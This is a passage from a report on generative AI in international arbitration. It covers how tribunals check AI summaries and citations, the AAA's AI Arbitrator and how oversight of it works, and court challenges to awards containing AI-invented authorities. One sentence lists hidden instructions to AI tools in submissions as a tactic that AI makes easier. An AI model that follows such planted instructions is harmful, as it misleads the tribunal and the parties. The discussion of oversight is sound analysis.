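| Open every authority | Invented or misdescribed judgments | 2.5 hours for 25 judgments | She confirms only that each case exists | Looking up a case exposes an invented one; misdescription is harder to catch |
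| Let parties correct summaries | Omitted defences and evidence | A week, and about 3 hours for each side | The lawyers ignore it or rewrite it as argument | No published test |

The checks take the chair almost nine hours. She would spend about five of those hours even without AI, since she has to read the statements and the authorities anyway. The other four add about 2,000 dollars to her fees, at 500 dollars an hour. She still has to read the witness statements, but the tool saves her time when she needs to find every mention of the port in 2,000 pages of exhibits or compare what six witnesses said about the same morning.

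Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that small distortions can build up as one AI output feeds the next, and recommends human checkpoints throughout the work, not just a final read-through. If the chronology dates the storm a day late, the list of issues may treat the storm as irrelevant to the delay, and a later draft may omit it. Each step may look correct by itself. The chair should therefore correct the chronology before using it for anything else. If she regenerates it, she has to check it again, because the same tool can give different outputs for the same input.

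### Counsel's unchecked output

While checking the authorities in the buyer's brief, the chair finds that two of the 25 judgments do not exist and that another held the opposite of what the brief claims. Under CIArb's guideline, using AI does not reduce anyone's responsibility, so the buyer's lawyers cannot blame the software. If they ignored a direction on AI, the tribunal can ask for an explanation, hear both sides, and then draw an adverse inference or order costs.

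An adverse inference is a better response to missing evidence than to invented case law. If the buyer refuses to explain how its software chose which emails to hand over, the tribunal might infer that the emails it held back were unhelpful to its case. An invented judgment in the buyer's brief supports no such inference about the facts. The tribunal can instead disregard it, give the seller time to answer a corrected brief, and make the buyer pay for that time. It should still consider the buyer's underlying argument, because the buyer's reading of the contract may be right even though its lawyer cited a fake case.

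English courts have referred lawyers to their regulators for this. An ICC arbitrator may not be free to do the same, because the exceptions to the new confidentiality duty do not clearly cover a voluntary report. She could ask the parties to consent to a report, but the buyer is unlikely to agree.

False citations and overlong submissions are easier to prevent than to deal with later. The first procedural order can set page limits and require each side to file a copy of every authority with the relevant passage marked, which is little work for counsel who have read the cases. A&O Shearman's *Generative AI And International Arbitration* (2026) lists long and inaccurate submissions, fabricated evidence and hidden instructions to AI tools among the tactics that generative AI makes easier, and describes them as more dangerous in expedited cases decided on documents alone. More ICC cases may soon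 be decided this way. For arbitration agreements made from June 2026, the expedited procedure applies automatically to disputes of up to 4 million dollars, and parties can choose a new track that aims at an award within three months.

According to A&O Shearman, many tribunals now require parties, counsel and experts to disclose how they use AI. When something has gone wrong, the tribunal should ask who checked the citations and how. It rarely needs the prompts, which may be privileged.

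### Review by the co-arbitrators and the ICC

The chair circulates a 60-page draft award. The other two arbitrators should each have written a provisional view on every issue before they see it, for the same reason she did. They can divide the clerical checks, with one opening the authorities and the other recalculating the damages. Each still has to decide the case personally and read the reasons against the main evidence. This takes each of them perhaps a day.

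Three arbitrators can catch far more errors than one, but only if they review the draft independently. The illustrative draft in the previous section contained 0.8 errors on average. If each arbitrator independently caught half of them, an eighth would remain, or 0.1 per draft, compared with 0.4 after a single reviewer. If all three rely on the same AI summary, they will tend to miss the same omissions, and the result will be closer to 0.4. The review becomes a formality when each assumes that another has checked the draft. ICC tribunals may now sign awards electronically after consulting the parties, which makes signing easier. No experiment seems to have measured how well panels catch errors in AI drafts.

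Arbitrators need to find mistakes before they sign an award. Under several of the AAA's rules, they can normally correct only clerical, technical or computational errors after issuing it and may not decide the merits again, according to a Mondaq article on AI and challenges to awards. According to the same article, the AAAi Standards leave unclear what the remedy would be if an arbitrator misused AI.

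In an ICC arbitration, the ICC's court of arbitration then scrutinises every draft award. The court is an administrative body that does not decide disputes. *The ICC Court's Scrutiny Function under Article 34* (2026) describes this step as mandatory, because no tribunal can issue an award until the court approves it. According to Wolters Kluwer, the court considers, as far as practicable, whether the award will be valid and enforceable and whether it meets the mandatory law of the place of arbitration. Few other institutions review drafts as strictly.

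This scrutiny could catch an arithmetic error, a claim that the draft never decides or an authority that someone looks up and cannot find. It is much less likely to reveal that the draft ignores one witness, unless the reviewers also study the evidence. It could also do harm if arbitrators check their drafts less carefully because they expect the ICC to find their mistakes. There seem to be no published figures on how many AI errors the scrutiny has caught.

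### The statement in the award and the usage log

CIArb suggests that arbitrators consider addressing AI in the award if its use was contentious. A short statement is sensible even when nobody objected, but it needs to be specific, because any tribunal could write "The tribunal used AI responsibly." In the pump dispute, the award could state that the tribunal used a named tool to search the exhibits and summarise six witness statements, that the parties corrected the summary, that each arbitrator read the statements, and that no arbitrator used AI to draft the reasons. It should also record the seller's objection and how the tribunal dealt with it.

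Writing this record takes ten minutes. It catches no errors by itself, although having to sign it may remind an arbitrator of a check she skipped. Signing it carelessly also creates a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that if a tribunal denies using AI and the award suggests otherwise, the discrepancy becomes part of the evidence in a challenge.

The statement is easier to write accurately if the tribunal has kept a log. CIArb's templates contain no clause on one, so the tribunal has to add its own. A few entries from the pump dispute might look like this:

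| Date | Tool | Task | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Version 3.1 | Find mentions of weather in the exhibits | Chair opened all 22 passages | 5 were irrelevant |
| 11 May | Version 3.1 | Summarise six witness statements | Chair compared it with the statements; parties corrected it | 3 changes, including the storm |
| 2 June | Version 3.2 | Check that 25 judgments exist | A co-arbitrator opened each one | 2 invented, 1 misdescribed |
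| 9 June | Version 3.2 | Second opinion on issue 3 | Chair tested the arguments against the file | In the tribunal's private record |

The version column shows that the summary came from an older model than the later work, which matters if someone finds a fault in one of them. The tribunal should also save each output with the prompt and settings used, because running the same prompt again may produce different text.

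Twenty log entries at two minutes each take 40 minutes. A log reminds honest arbitrators what they did and makes a false account harder to sustain. It becomes a formality if someone fills it in from memory on the last day and writes "output verified" in every row. There is no evidence that keeping a log makes awards more accurate.

The tribunal can protect its deliberations by keeping the log in two parts. The parties may see the first part, which records the tool, version, task, documents and checks, as in the table. The second part stays with the tribunal and contains the text of prompts that show an arbitrator's thinking, the answers to them and the provisional notes. The arbitrators can share with each other whatever feeds into their joint discussions, while the ICC's staff need at most the first part.

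Even a short entry can reveal which way an arbitrator is leaning. The entry for 9 June refers only to issue 3, because "Asked for arguments against accepting the storm defence" would show the seller that the chair was leaning its way. The parties should receive their part of the record when the hearing ends, while they can still object, and any later entries with the award.

The private part is still a record. SCC Online reports that Charlie Morgan, speaking at one of its events, observed that prompts and outputs may become relevant in later disputes, and that lawyers are often unusually candid with AI systems. Arbitrators may be candid too. An arbitrator who deletes her prompts after the losing party complains will look as if she is hiding something, even if she is only protecting the deliberations. The first procedural order should therefore fix how long the tribunal keeps each part. That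 period should be at least the three months that the Model Law allows for an application to set the award aside, and may need to be longer because the winner may not seek enforcement abroad until years later.

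## The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers a ready-made procedure that includes the AI, the checks and a human reviewer at a fixed price, whereas the chair in the pump dispute had to design her own checks around a tool she had picked. The AAA opened this service, the AI Arbitrator, in November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. The current version of its rulebook, the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), took effect on 18 February 2026.

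### From filing to award

Suppose a roofing subcontractor claims 60,000 dollars in unpaid invoices, and the main contractor refuses to pay because the roof leaked. Under the rules and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the case would run as follows:

1. The subcontractor files online, agrees to the procedure and pays 2,500 dollars. The contractor has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee and, where the contract provides for AAA arbitration, runs an ordinary case.
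2. The subcontractor files its arguments and evidence, the contractor answers, and the subcontractor replies. Each step takes up to ten business days, and there is no hearing.
3. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
4. The AI generates a timeline and summaries of the whole case, including the main issues. The parties can comment on these for the human arbitrator.
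5. The AI drafts summaries of the key issues, which the human arbitrator can edit. It then analyses each issue, and the human can give it feedback.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and costs.
7. The human approves, edits or rewrites the draft, signs it and issues it. Afterwards the human can correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

The parties can correct a summary that leaves out the leak, but they never see the analysis in step 5 or the draft award. So if the AI wrongly concludes that the contractor accepted the roof by making a part payment, only the human arbitrator can correct the mistake.

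If both sides use all their time and nobody files a counterclaim, the deadlines add up to 45 business days (nine weeks), plus the feedback stage, which has no set length under the rules. A counterclaim can extend this by up to two weeks. After both sides have opted in, neither can withdraw on its own, but they can agree to move the case elsewhere. The AAA can also remove a case that does not fit the platform.

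### How the AI selects the human, and what the human must read

The AI selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster, and the rules give no criteria for the selection. Either party may object on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence. On a literal reading, the AAA must then remove the arbitrator even if it thinks the objection is weak, and the AI appoints another. Nothing limits the number of objections, so a respondent who wants to delay the case could keep objecting.

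The parties have therefore chosen a procedure and an institution, but they can only reject a human arbitrator, not choose one. The system that drafts the award also picks the arbitrator who checks it. There is no evidence that it favours arbitrators who readily approve drafts, but the AAA could remove the suspicion by publishing how the selection works.

The rules require the human to review the draft award, but not expressly to read the parties' submissions. One rule limits the human to the arguments and evidence in those submissions, but it does not require the human to consider them. The rules also refer to an arbitrator who will "hear and decide the case" and who must act diligently, which probably implies a duty to read the file. Adding a sentence that states this duty would remove the doubt.

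It is also unclear how long the human arbitrator has to review the file. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback. According to National Law Review, the human arbitrator joins before the parties comment on the case summary, which would leave time to read the submissions first. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* says the appointment comes after the feedback stage. If that is right, the conflict check, any objection and the review must all fit into about a week.

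### How the AAA built and tested the model

The AAA developed the tool with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. They trained it on more than 1,500 of the AAA's construction awards, then refined it with examples that experts had labelled. Construction lawyers and arbitrators tested successive versions. A feature in The Verge, excerpted in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, reports that the system runs on OpenAI's models. The AAA also uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant text in a chosen collection and gives it to the model to work from (American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*).

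The awards are sensible training material for the style and structure of construction reasoning, but they state the facts as the arbitrator found them after weighing the evidence. If the AAA used only the awards, the model learned mostly from cases in which the arbitrator had already settled the factual disputes. In the roofing case, the hard question may be whether the leak came from bad workmanship or from another trade's drilling, and the model would need to compare photographs, emails and inspection reports to answer it. Mondaq also raises a question about confidentiality, since the parties to those 1,500 arbitrations may not have expected the AAA to use their awards this way.

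The AAA says it evaluates the tool for reliability and bias. Its rules and main product pages give no error rate, and no independent test seems to exist.

### Case numbers and claimed savings

The AI Arbitrator had one case on its docket in February 2026, according to *The surprising case for AI judges*, The Verge's interview with Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's president. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in May that the tool had not issued an award as of March, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. No later count seems to be public. In July, the AAA still offered it only for construction cases but planned to add other fields, according to its *AI Arbitration Explained*. McCormack was due to step down on 2 October 2026 (Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*), and her successor may change the pace of expansion.

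The savings figures all come from the AAA, and they vary. Its product page advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and time savings of 20 to 25 per cent, although the answers further down the page give the cost saving as 35 per cent or more. The July article describes cases as up to 25 per cent faster, while Quinn Emanuel reports time savings "starting at 20–25%", so the maximum in one account is close to the minimum in the other.

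These numbers cannot come from experience with binding awards, because the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertised cost savings of more than 35 per cent in a flyer dated 8 October 2025, before the service opened. They must come from pilot tests, but the AAA does not say how many cases it tested, what it compared them with, or whether "cost" includes the parties' legal fees. The claim is plausible for the arbitration fees, since the AI does work that an arbitrator would otherwise charge for. It is less clear for the total bill, because the parties still have to gather evidence and write up to four rounds of submissions.

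### How often the human changes the draft

The AAA has not published how often the human arbitrator changes the AI's result, which would be the most useful figure. The law firm Travers Smith thinks parties would want to know, in each case, whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision.

A low rate of human changes to the AI's drafts is ambiguous. If arbitrators change the winner or the amount in 3 awards out of 100, they could have caught three of four errors or three of 30, and the published rate would be 3 per cent either way. A high rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the drafts are poor or that arbitrators rewrite sound decisions to suit their own taste.

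The human arbitrator can correct the AI's issue analysis before the AI writes the award, so an unchanged draft award may follow from a heavily corrected analysis. A useful statistic on human changes would have to count changes at both stages and separate changes to the result from changes to the wording.

A small sample of awards would also be misleading. If the first 20 awards all matched their drafts, the true share of awards that differ from their drafts could still be about 14 per cent.

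The AAA could learn much more by giving some closed files to two arbitrators who work without AI. If the two disagree in 15 files out of 100, while arbitrators who see a draft depart from it in only 3, the draft is probably influencing their decisions. The comparison would show how much of the decision the human is making, but it would not prove that the awards are worse, since two reasonable arbitrators can disagree. The AAA could also plant errors in the practice files it uses to train arbitrators and publish how many they find.

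Overall figures on how often arbitrators overrule the AI would be better than the case-by-case disclosure that Travers Smith suggests. A losing party who learned that the AI had decided in its favour would have a strong reason to contest the award, which would discourage arbitrators from overruling the AI. The AAA has little commercial reason to publish the figures, because a high rate would make the tool look bad and a low rate would make the arbitrators' review look like a formality. In September 2026 it launched an AI Ambassador programme with four working groups, on AI evidence and procedure, emerging AI disputes, automated transactions, and digital assets (Mondaq). The evidence and procedure group could take up the question.

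### The six conditions of meaningful oversight

| Condition | What the design provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Arbitrators with training in reviewing AI analyses | How well they find errors after the training |
| The record | The submissions, with the parties' corrections to the summaries | No express duty to read them |
| Time | Simple, documents-only files | Five business days after feedback closes |
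| Freedom to reject | Power to rewrite the whole draft without giving reasons | Whether a rewrite earns extra pay |
| Own view | Feedback on the AI's analysis before it drafts the award | No step for deciding before seeing that analysis |
| Responsibility | A named arbitrator signs the award | The parties agree not to call the arbitrator to testify |

The design is strongest in how it handles the record, because the parties correct the summaries while the human arbitrator can still use the corrections. Few ordinary tribunals ask the parties whether the tribunal has understood the case correctly.

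The fee makes it harder to judge whether the arbitrator has enough time to review the draft. The 2,500 dollars covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. At 500 dollars an hour, it would pay for five hours if the AAA kept nothing. If the roofing file runs to 150 pages of about 400 words, reading it at 250 words a minute takes four hours, before the arbitrator compares any findings with the evidence. An arbitrator may well do the work anyway, but the fee is adequate only if most drafts need little of it.

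The design is weakest at protecting the arbitrator's independent judgment. The arbitrator edits the AI's account of the issues, reads its analysis of each one, and then receives a finished award. By that point the arbitrator has seen the AI's answer at least twice. Experiments with radiologists and physicians, described earlier, suggest that even experts who know the advice comes from a machine often follow it when it is wrong. Under the rules, parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision" that the arbitrator then reviews. The AAA's product page denies that the AI makes case decisions on its own, but the rules seem to describe the workflow more accurately.

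The AAA could easily improve this, because its workflow already has a natural place to pause. After the arbitrator edits the list of issues, the platform could withhold the AI's analyses until the arbitrator enters a provisional answer on each issue. Deciding first may not help arbitrators catch many more errors, as the trials with doctors suggest, but the award would start from the arbitrator's judgment. The AAA could also use the stored answers to measure how often arbitrators and the AI agree before the AI influences them.

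ADR Chambers, a Canadian competitor, gives the human arbitrator a smaller role. In August 2026 it launched aiADR for small disputes (ADR Chambers, 2026). The AI makes the findings and reaches the decision, and a human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound. Reviewers can find the reasoning sound but prefer a different result, so they may approve awards that no human would have written. The AAA's arbitrators at least have an express power to rewrite awards.

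### The AAA's case and its critics

McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, mainly argues that human decisions are less reliable than people assume. In the Verge interview she pointed to appeal courts' frequent reversals and to wrongful convictions, which she put at 3 to 5 per cent of cases. She thinks a more predictable system would also prevent disputes, because businesses could plan around the likely result. But the conviction figure concerns criminal trials, often before juries, and doesn't measure how often arbitrators wrongly decide disputes over unpaid invoices. Without an error rate for the AI, nobody can compare its accuracy with that of human arbitrators.

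Her other argument concerns procedural fairness. People accept losing more readily if they feel that the decision-maker heard and understood them, and the AI restates each side's case and checks with them that it is right. That is an advantage over a tribunal that shows how it understood the case only in its award. The risk is that an accurate summary of the contractor's defence will make the contractor feel heard even if the human arbitrator never studies the photographs of the leak.

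The AAA's most practical argument for the AI arbitrator is that it widens access to arbitration. Smaller companies and parties without lawyers account for nearly 40 per cent of the AAA's commercial and construction cases, according to its *Faster. Better. Smarter*. The fixed fee is about 4 per cent of the subcontractor's claim, low enough to make a dispute of that size worth bringing.

Critics quoted by Quinn Emanuel object that weighing evidence, judging credibility and reaching a just result need human judgment. This objection has less force while the tool handles only documents, although written accounts can also conflict. A Mondaq article from before the summer of 2026 makes a criticism that is harder to answer. It found no firm guidance from the AAA on how thoroughly the human reviews the submissions and the award. The AAA says a trained arbitrator validates every output for "logic,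 fairness, and legal soundness", but does not explain how.

### The Resolution Simulator

The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a related product, the Resolution Simulator, on 4 March 2026. One party submits its documents and receives a simulated decision that uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. It covers documents-only commercial and construction disputes, and a party might use it to decide whether to settle. Mondaq expected it to open in June, but the AAA still described the launch as upcoming in its article of 17 July.

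The simulator's result binds nobody, so it raises no question of delegated judgment. Its weakness is that it works from one side's material. If the subcontractor lacks the contractor's inspection report or leaves it out, the forecast would be too optimistic. A careful lawyer would also write the opponent's best case and submit it to the simulator.

The AI Arbitrator's rules include another non-binding option, in which both parties take part and agree at the start that the human arbitrator's award will be only advisory. This option is better when the facts are in dispute, because the other side will supply the missing report.

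### Consent when one side writes the contract

Both parties to a construction dispute currently have to opt in to the AI arbitrator. Two building firms that accept a quick, cheap procedure after a dispute has arisen know what they are giving up, except that they don't know how closely a human will review the AI's work.

In consumer and employment disputes, the company usually writes the arbitration clause and the other person accepts it with the rest of the contract. The AAA does not yet offer the AI Arbitrator for these disputes, but its rules already cover all two-party disputes on the platform. Travers Smith lists consumer contracts among the likely areas for expansion.

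The present rules leave it uncertain whether a clause in a standard contract could bind a customer to the AI procedure. Quinn Emanuel writes that parties may agree to the procedure in advance. Under one rule, agreeing to use the AI Arbitrator counts as agreeing to the rulebook. Another lets a respondent who does not agree at the filing stage move to ordinary arbitration, but does not specify whether an earlier clause removes that choice. Only the AAA may interpret the rules, so it would decide the question.

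Consent through such a clause would mean little, both because few people read phone contracts and because the rules have no procedure for obtaining documents from the other side. Two builders usually both have the contract and the invoices, but a dismissed employee may need emails that only the employer has. In a documents-only case, that employee would lose for lack of evidence. Even a careful human reviewer could not help, because the arbitrator may consider only what the parties submitted.

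The company would also know far more than the customer about how the decision-maker decides cases. A business with thousands of similar contracts could run typical disputes through the Resolution Simulator, if the AAA extended it to them, and learn how the model applies a particular refund clause. It could then reword the clause until the simulated decisions favoured it. A customer with one dispute would have no comparable way to learn this. Companies already learn from experience which human arbitrators favour them, but they cannot test a case on the same arbitrator as often as they like.

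McCormack defends consumer and employment arbitration by arguing that people are much more likely to get a hearing and some award there than in court. She adds that the AAA requires businesses to file their consumer clauses and meet its due-process protocols. Those protocols are a suitable place for a rule on AI, because the AAA can refuse to administer a clause that breaks them. The rule could let customers and employees choose the AI Arbitrator only after a dispute has arisen, and keep ordinary arbitration available to them at no higher price. The filing fee would also need to change, because a customer with a 600-dollar claim would not pay 2,500 dollars to file it.

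Companies may reply that they need to know their procedure in advance to budget for thousands of claims. But if the tool is as quick, cheap and fair as the AAA says, most people with a small claim should be willing to choose it when asked.

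## Proving in court that oversight failed

A party who suspects that an arbitrator signed an AI draft without reviewing it has to persuade a court of this, usually with little evidence beyond the award itself. Courts have decided very few such cases. The most detailed ruling so far is from Quebec, in a case where the evidence was unusually good.

### The Quebec award

The dispute was about payment for empty places in a care home. In August 2019, a company called Osman signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority, now part of Santé Québec, but the first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted payment for the time in between, an estimated 1,225,000 Canadian dollars. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021.

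Osman belonged to ARIHQ, an association of care homes whose national agreement with the health ministry gave a home 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement in such disputes. Only written consent could extend this limit. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal. The authority asked the arbitrator, whom the parties had picked from a list of ten, to reject the claim as late. He heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and rejected the claim a month later.

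ARIHQ and Osman applied for annulment in early November, close to the three-month deadline. According to the Québec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), the arbitrator had based his legal reasoning on these authorities:

- an article on time limits, supposedly published by the Quebec bar in 2016, which is untraceable;
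- three court decisions that do not exist, and whose reference numbers lead to unrelated cases;
- an arbitral award that SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed does not exist.

A real decision has a similar reference number, but it concerns a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, whereas the arbitrator had cited his source as an example of a 30-day limit in a contract. He relied on no other authorities. The award's remaining citations were in passages summarising the parties' arguments.

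The health authority argued that, without expert evidence, the court should not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI or that the decisions did not exist. Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed. In a civil case, a party only has to show that something is more likely than not, and anyone could look up the reference numbers and see what they referred to. He inferred from the invented decisions that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. The judgment mentions no admission by the arbitrator.

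That inference is reasonable, but the arbitrator could have decided on his own that a notice sent nearly three years late was too late, and only then asked a chatbot for authorities to support that view. In that case he would have delegated the research and perhaps the drafting, but not the decision. The Dutch court in the Yukos case, which wanted proof that the assistant had taken part in the decision, might have reached a different conclusion on this evidence.

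The authority was right that AI use is not on Quebec's list of grounds for annulment. But one of those grounds is that the tribunal did not follow the applicable arbitral procedure, and the Québec Superior Court held that a breach of procedure can take place during deliberations as well as at the hearing. It then applied a test from earlier cases, which has three parts:

1. The nature of the breach. Here every authority the arbitrator relied on was invented, so the judge considered the breach serious.
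2. The integrity of the process. The breach could damage the parties' confidence in the result and in arbitration generally.
3. The effect on the award. A party could reasonably think that checking the decisions would have led the arbitrator to reconsider, so the breach probably had an important effect.

Justice Sheehan added that not every award with wrong references or AI-assisted drafting should be set aside. The result might differ if the arbitrator had made minimal use of AI or had used it on a less important issue. He also accepted that decision-makers may use software. The health authority had cited Federal Court cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays visa applications to immigration officers. He distinguished them because the evidence there showed that the officer, not the software, had made the decision.

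### Why a defensible result did not save the award

ARIHQ and Osman also argued that the award was contrary to public policy. They said the 90-day limit violated Quebec's civil code, which forbids parties to agree on a limitation period different from the statutory one, three years for breach of contract.

The judge rejected this argument. Following the Supreme Court of Canada, he held that a court must ask whether the result of an award offends public policy, and may not annul the award on the ground that the arbitrator misread a statute. He added that the result was compatible with existing law. In a 2012 construction case, Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a clause that required a contractor to give notice of its claim within 120 days. Such a clause does not shorten the limitation period, because the right to sue arises only once the contractor has given notice.

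The court annulled the award even though the arbitrator could have cited a real appellate decision to support his result. Osman may now go through a second arbitration and lose again for the same reason, so it is fair to ask what the annulment achieved.

One answer is that the court could not correct the award. Quebec law forbids judges from re-examining the merits, so Justice Sheehan could not replace the invented authorities with a real one and declare the arbitrator correct. He noted that in an appeal or a judicial review, where the judge does examine the decision itself, a sound decision might stand despite a procedural breach.

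The result was also not inevitable, though it was defensible. A different arbitrator had decided the same question differently in another dispute. The reasoning was doubtful too, because the arbitrator treated the 90 days as a contractual forfeiture period, while the judge thought that only legislation can create one. An arbitrator who had looked for the authorities and failed to find them would have had to reconsider the clause.

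The judgment's weak point is its finding that the breach "probably" affected the result. The judge's own discussion of the construction case suggests that a careful arbitrator could easily have reached the same conclusion. He showed only that nobody can know what this arbitrator would have decided after checking the authorities. That is a good reason to annul an award when every authority is invented, but a much weaker one when only one in ten is.

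### LaPaglia v. Valve

The American case had weaker evidence, and the court never assessed it. John LaPaglia, who bought games on Valve's Steam platform, claimed $3,266.72 in damages, alleging that Valve's monopoly had raised prices. The arbitrator heard his claim with those of 22 other customers and rejected all of them in January 2025.

LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to vacate the award on three grounds. He had not agreed to the joint hearing, the arbitrator had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and the arbitrator had handed his role to AI. LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, supported the last of these with several pieces of evidence:

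- The arbitrator told the parties during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club.
- The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, and the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief.
- The award contained statements that nobody had made in the case. One was that the game platform Roblox had succeeded with "more mature content like horror elements".
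- A law clerk gave ChatGPT the paragraph about Roblox, and it answered that a machine had probably written it.

The arbitrator had time to read the transcript, so the timing is not as suspicious. At 250 words a page, reading it would take about 33 hours, which is possible in 15 days even over Christmas, and he had sat through the hearing. The aviation article shows that he knew how to use ChatGPT, but many people do. The unsourced statements are better evidence, but people also add things they half remember.

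Valve answered that the evidence of AI use amounted to ChatGPT's opinion on one paragraph. It also pointed out that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for submitting citations fabricated by AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim* (2025). LaPaglia's petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. Valve also argued that humans write odd sentences and get facts wrong too, according to Reynolds in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*.

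The court dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. In the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro explained that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself let federal courts hear challenges to awards, so a challenger needs some other basis for jurisdiction. LaPaglia had two possibilities:

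- A question of federal law. He had made federal antitrust claims in the arbitration, but since the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Badgerow v. Walters*, a court may look only at the petition to vacate, and his petition raised no federal issue.
- A dispute of more than 75,000 dollars between citizens of different states. The award was for zero dollars. Even tripled, as antitrust law allows, his damages came to at most 9,800.16 dollars, and he had given no estimate of the lawyers' fees he hoped to recover.

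The judge therefore did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI, what evidence would prove it, or whether such use would exceed an arbitrator's powers. Even if the court had had jurisdiction, LaPaglia might not have won. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) suggests that he would have had to prove that the AI use amounted to manifest disregard of the law, or that it led the arbitrator to exceed the authority the contract gave him.

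Valve told the court that a Washington state court had confirmed the award on 30 June 2025, more than five months before the dismissal. Law360's case-tracking page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), had no later entry as of June 2026, though this does not rule out an appeal. The confirmation and the Federal Arbitration Act's three-month limit for challenging awards would probably both be obstacles to a new petition in state court.

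Under the ruling, challenges to awards in low-value consumer disputes will mostly go to state courts, because these disputes rarely meet the $75,000 threshold. These are also the disputes where a cheap AI-drafted award is most tempting. Those courts' decisions may differ from one state to the next.

### Copying without AI in Singapore

The most helpful ruling for future challengers may be one that didn't involve AI. Three companies were building part of an Indian freight railway when the government raised the minimum wage in 2017. They claimed extra payment from the company managing the project, and an arbitral tribunal in Singapore ruled in their favor in 2023. The tribunal's president had also chaired two other arbitrations about the same wage increase, against the same company but under different contracts. At least 212 of the award's 451 paragraphs came from the awards in those cases.

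In *DJP and others v DJO* (2025), Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon of the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the decision to set aside the whole award for breach of natural justice, the rules that require an unbiased decision-maker and a fair hearing. Mistakes in the award revealed the copying. The tribunal quoted a price formula from the wrong contract, applied Indian procedural law to interest and costs when Singapore law governed, and referred to calculations that the losing party had never submitted in that case. It also cited about 60 authorities that neither side had mentioned.

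The winners argued that each mistake, taken separately, was harmless. The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this mistake-by-mistake approach because the losing party was using the mistakes as evidence that the whole process had failed. The court asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would reasonably suspect that the tribunal had not kept an open mind. The losing party did not have to show what the president had been thinking, and the court said expressly that it was not suggesting bad faith.

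This is easier to prove than what Justice Sheehan looked for, because the challengers in Quebec had to show that delegation was more likely than not, while in Singapore a reasonable suspicion was enough. The Singapore judges also relied on the idea of anchoring, that a tribunal that starts from an earlier award may find it hard to consider the case afresh. A losing party could make the same argument about an arbitrator who starts from an AI draft.

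The comparison is imperfect. The president had already decided the wage question twice, so an observer had reason to think his mind was made up, whereas an arbitrator who opens an AI draft has not decided anything yet. The Singapore judges also objected that the president knew material from the other cases that the parties and his two colleagues had never seen. A tool that works only from the case file does not create that problem, but one that searches the web may.

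The judges accepted that an arbitrator may resolve two related disputes in the same way. In an earlier Singapore case, the court upheld the award of an arbitrator who had let the parties comment on his previous award and had explained how the disputes were similar and different. The same openness would probably help an arbitrator who shows the parties an AI summary and records what she changed.

The origin of the copied text also matters. The judges thought that copying from a textbook without credit would rarely justify setting an award aside, but that copying one party's submissions might suggest the arbitrator adopted that party's position without thinking. AI text falls somewhere between the two. A neutral paragraph on the burden of proof is closer to the textbook, while an analysis of why the seller should lose is much closer to the submissions.

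### What a party can use as evidence

In both successful challenges, the arbitrator's mistakes revealed the copying or the AI use. The Singapore case also depended on luck. Lim, D'Costa and Campbell note in *Arbitration* that the copying was discovered because the same company was the respondent in all the cases. The judges observed that confidentiality makes copying from other awards much harder to detect.

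Delegation is even harder to prove when the draft contains no mistakes. Suppose that two arbitrators sign AI drafts unread. One uses a chatbot that invents judgments, and the other uses a tool that cites only real ones. Both have failed to decide their cases, but a court will probably hear only about the first. As the tools improve, fewer drafts will contain invented cases, so the kind of evidence that decided the Quebec case will become rarer even if arbitrators delegate just as much.

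Writing style is weak evidence that AI wrote a text. ChatGPT judged the Roblox paragraph to be AI-written because of its awkward phrasing, redundancy and incoherence, which describe hurried human writing just as well. Other readers suspect AI when a text is unusually smooth, so both clumsy and polished prose can be taken as signs of AI.

Dedicated AI detectors might do better than a chatbot, but even a fairly accurate one could mislead a court. Suppose, for illustration, that AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 awards, and that a detector flags 80 of those and 10 per cent of the 900 that humans wrote. Of the 170 flagged awards, humans wrote 90, so a flagged award is slightly more likely to be human work. If other evidence had already put the probability of AI drafting at 50 per cent, the same flag would raise it to about 89 per cent. A detector's result could therefore support a case but would not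 be enough to prove it. Even a perfect detector would identify only who wrote the words, and courts have long tolerated awards that a secretary drafted.

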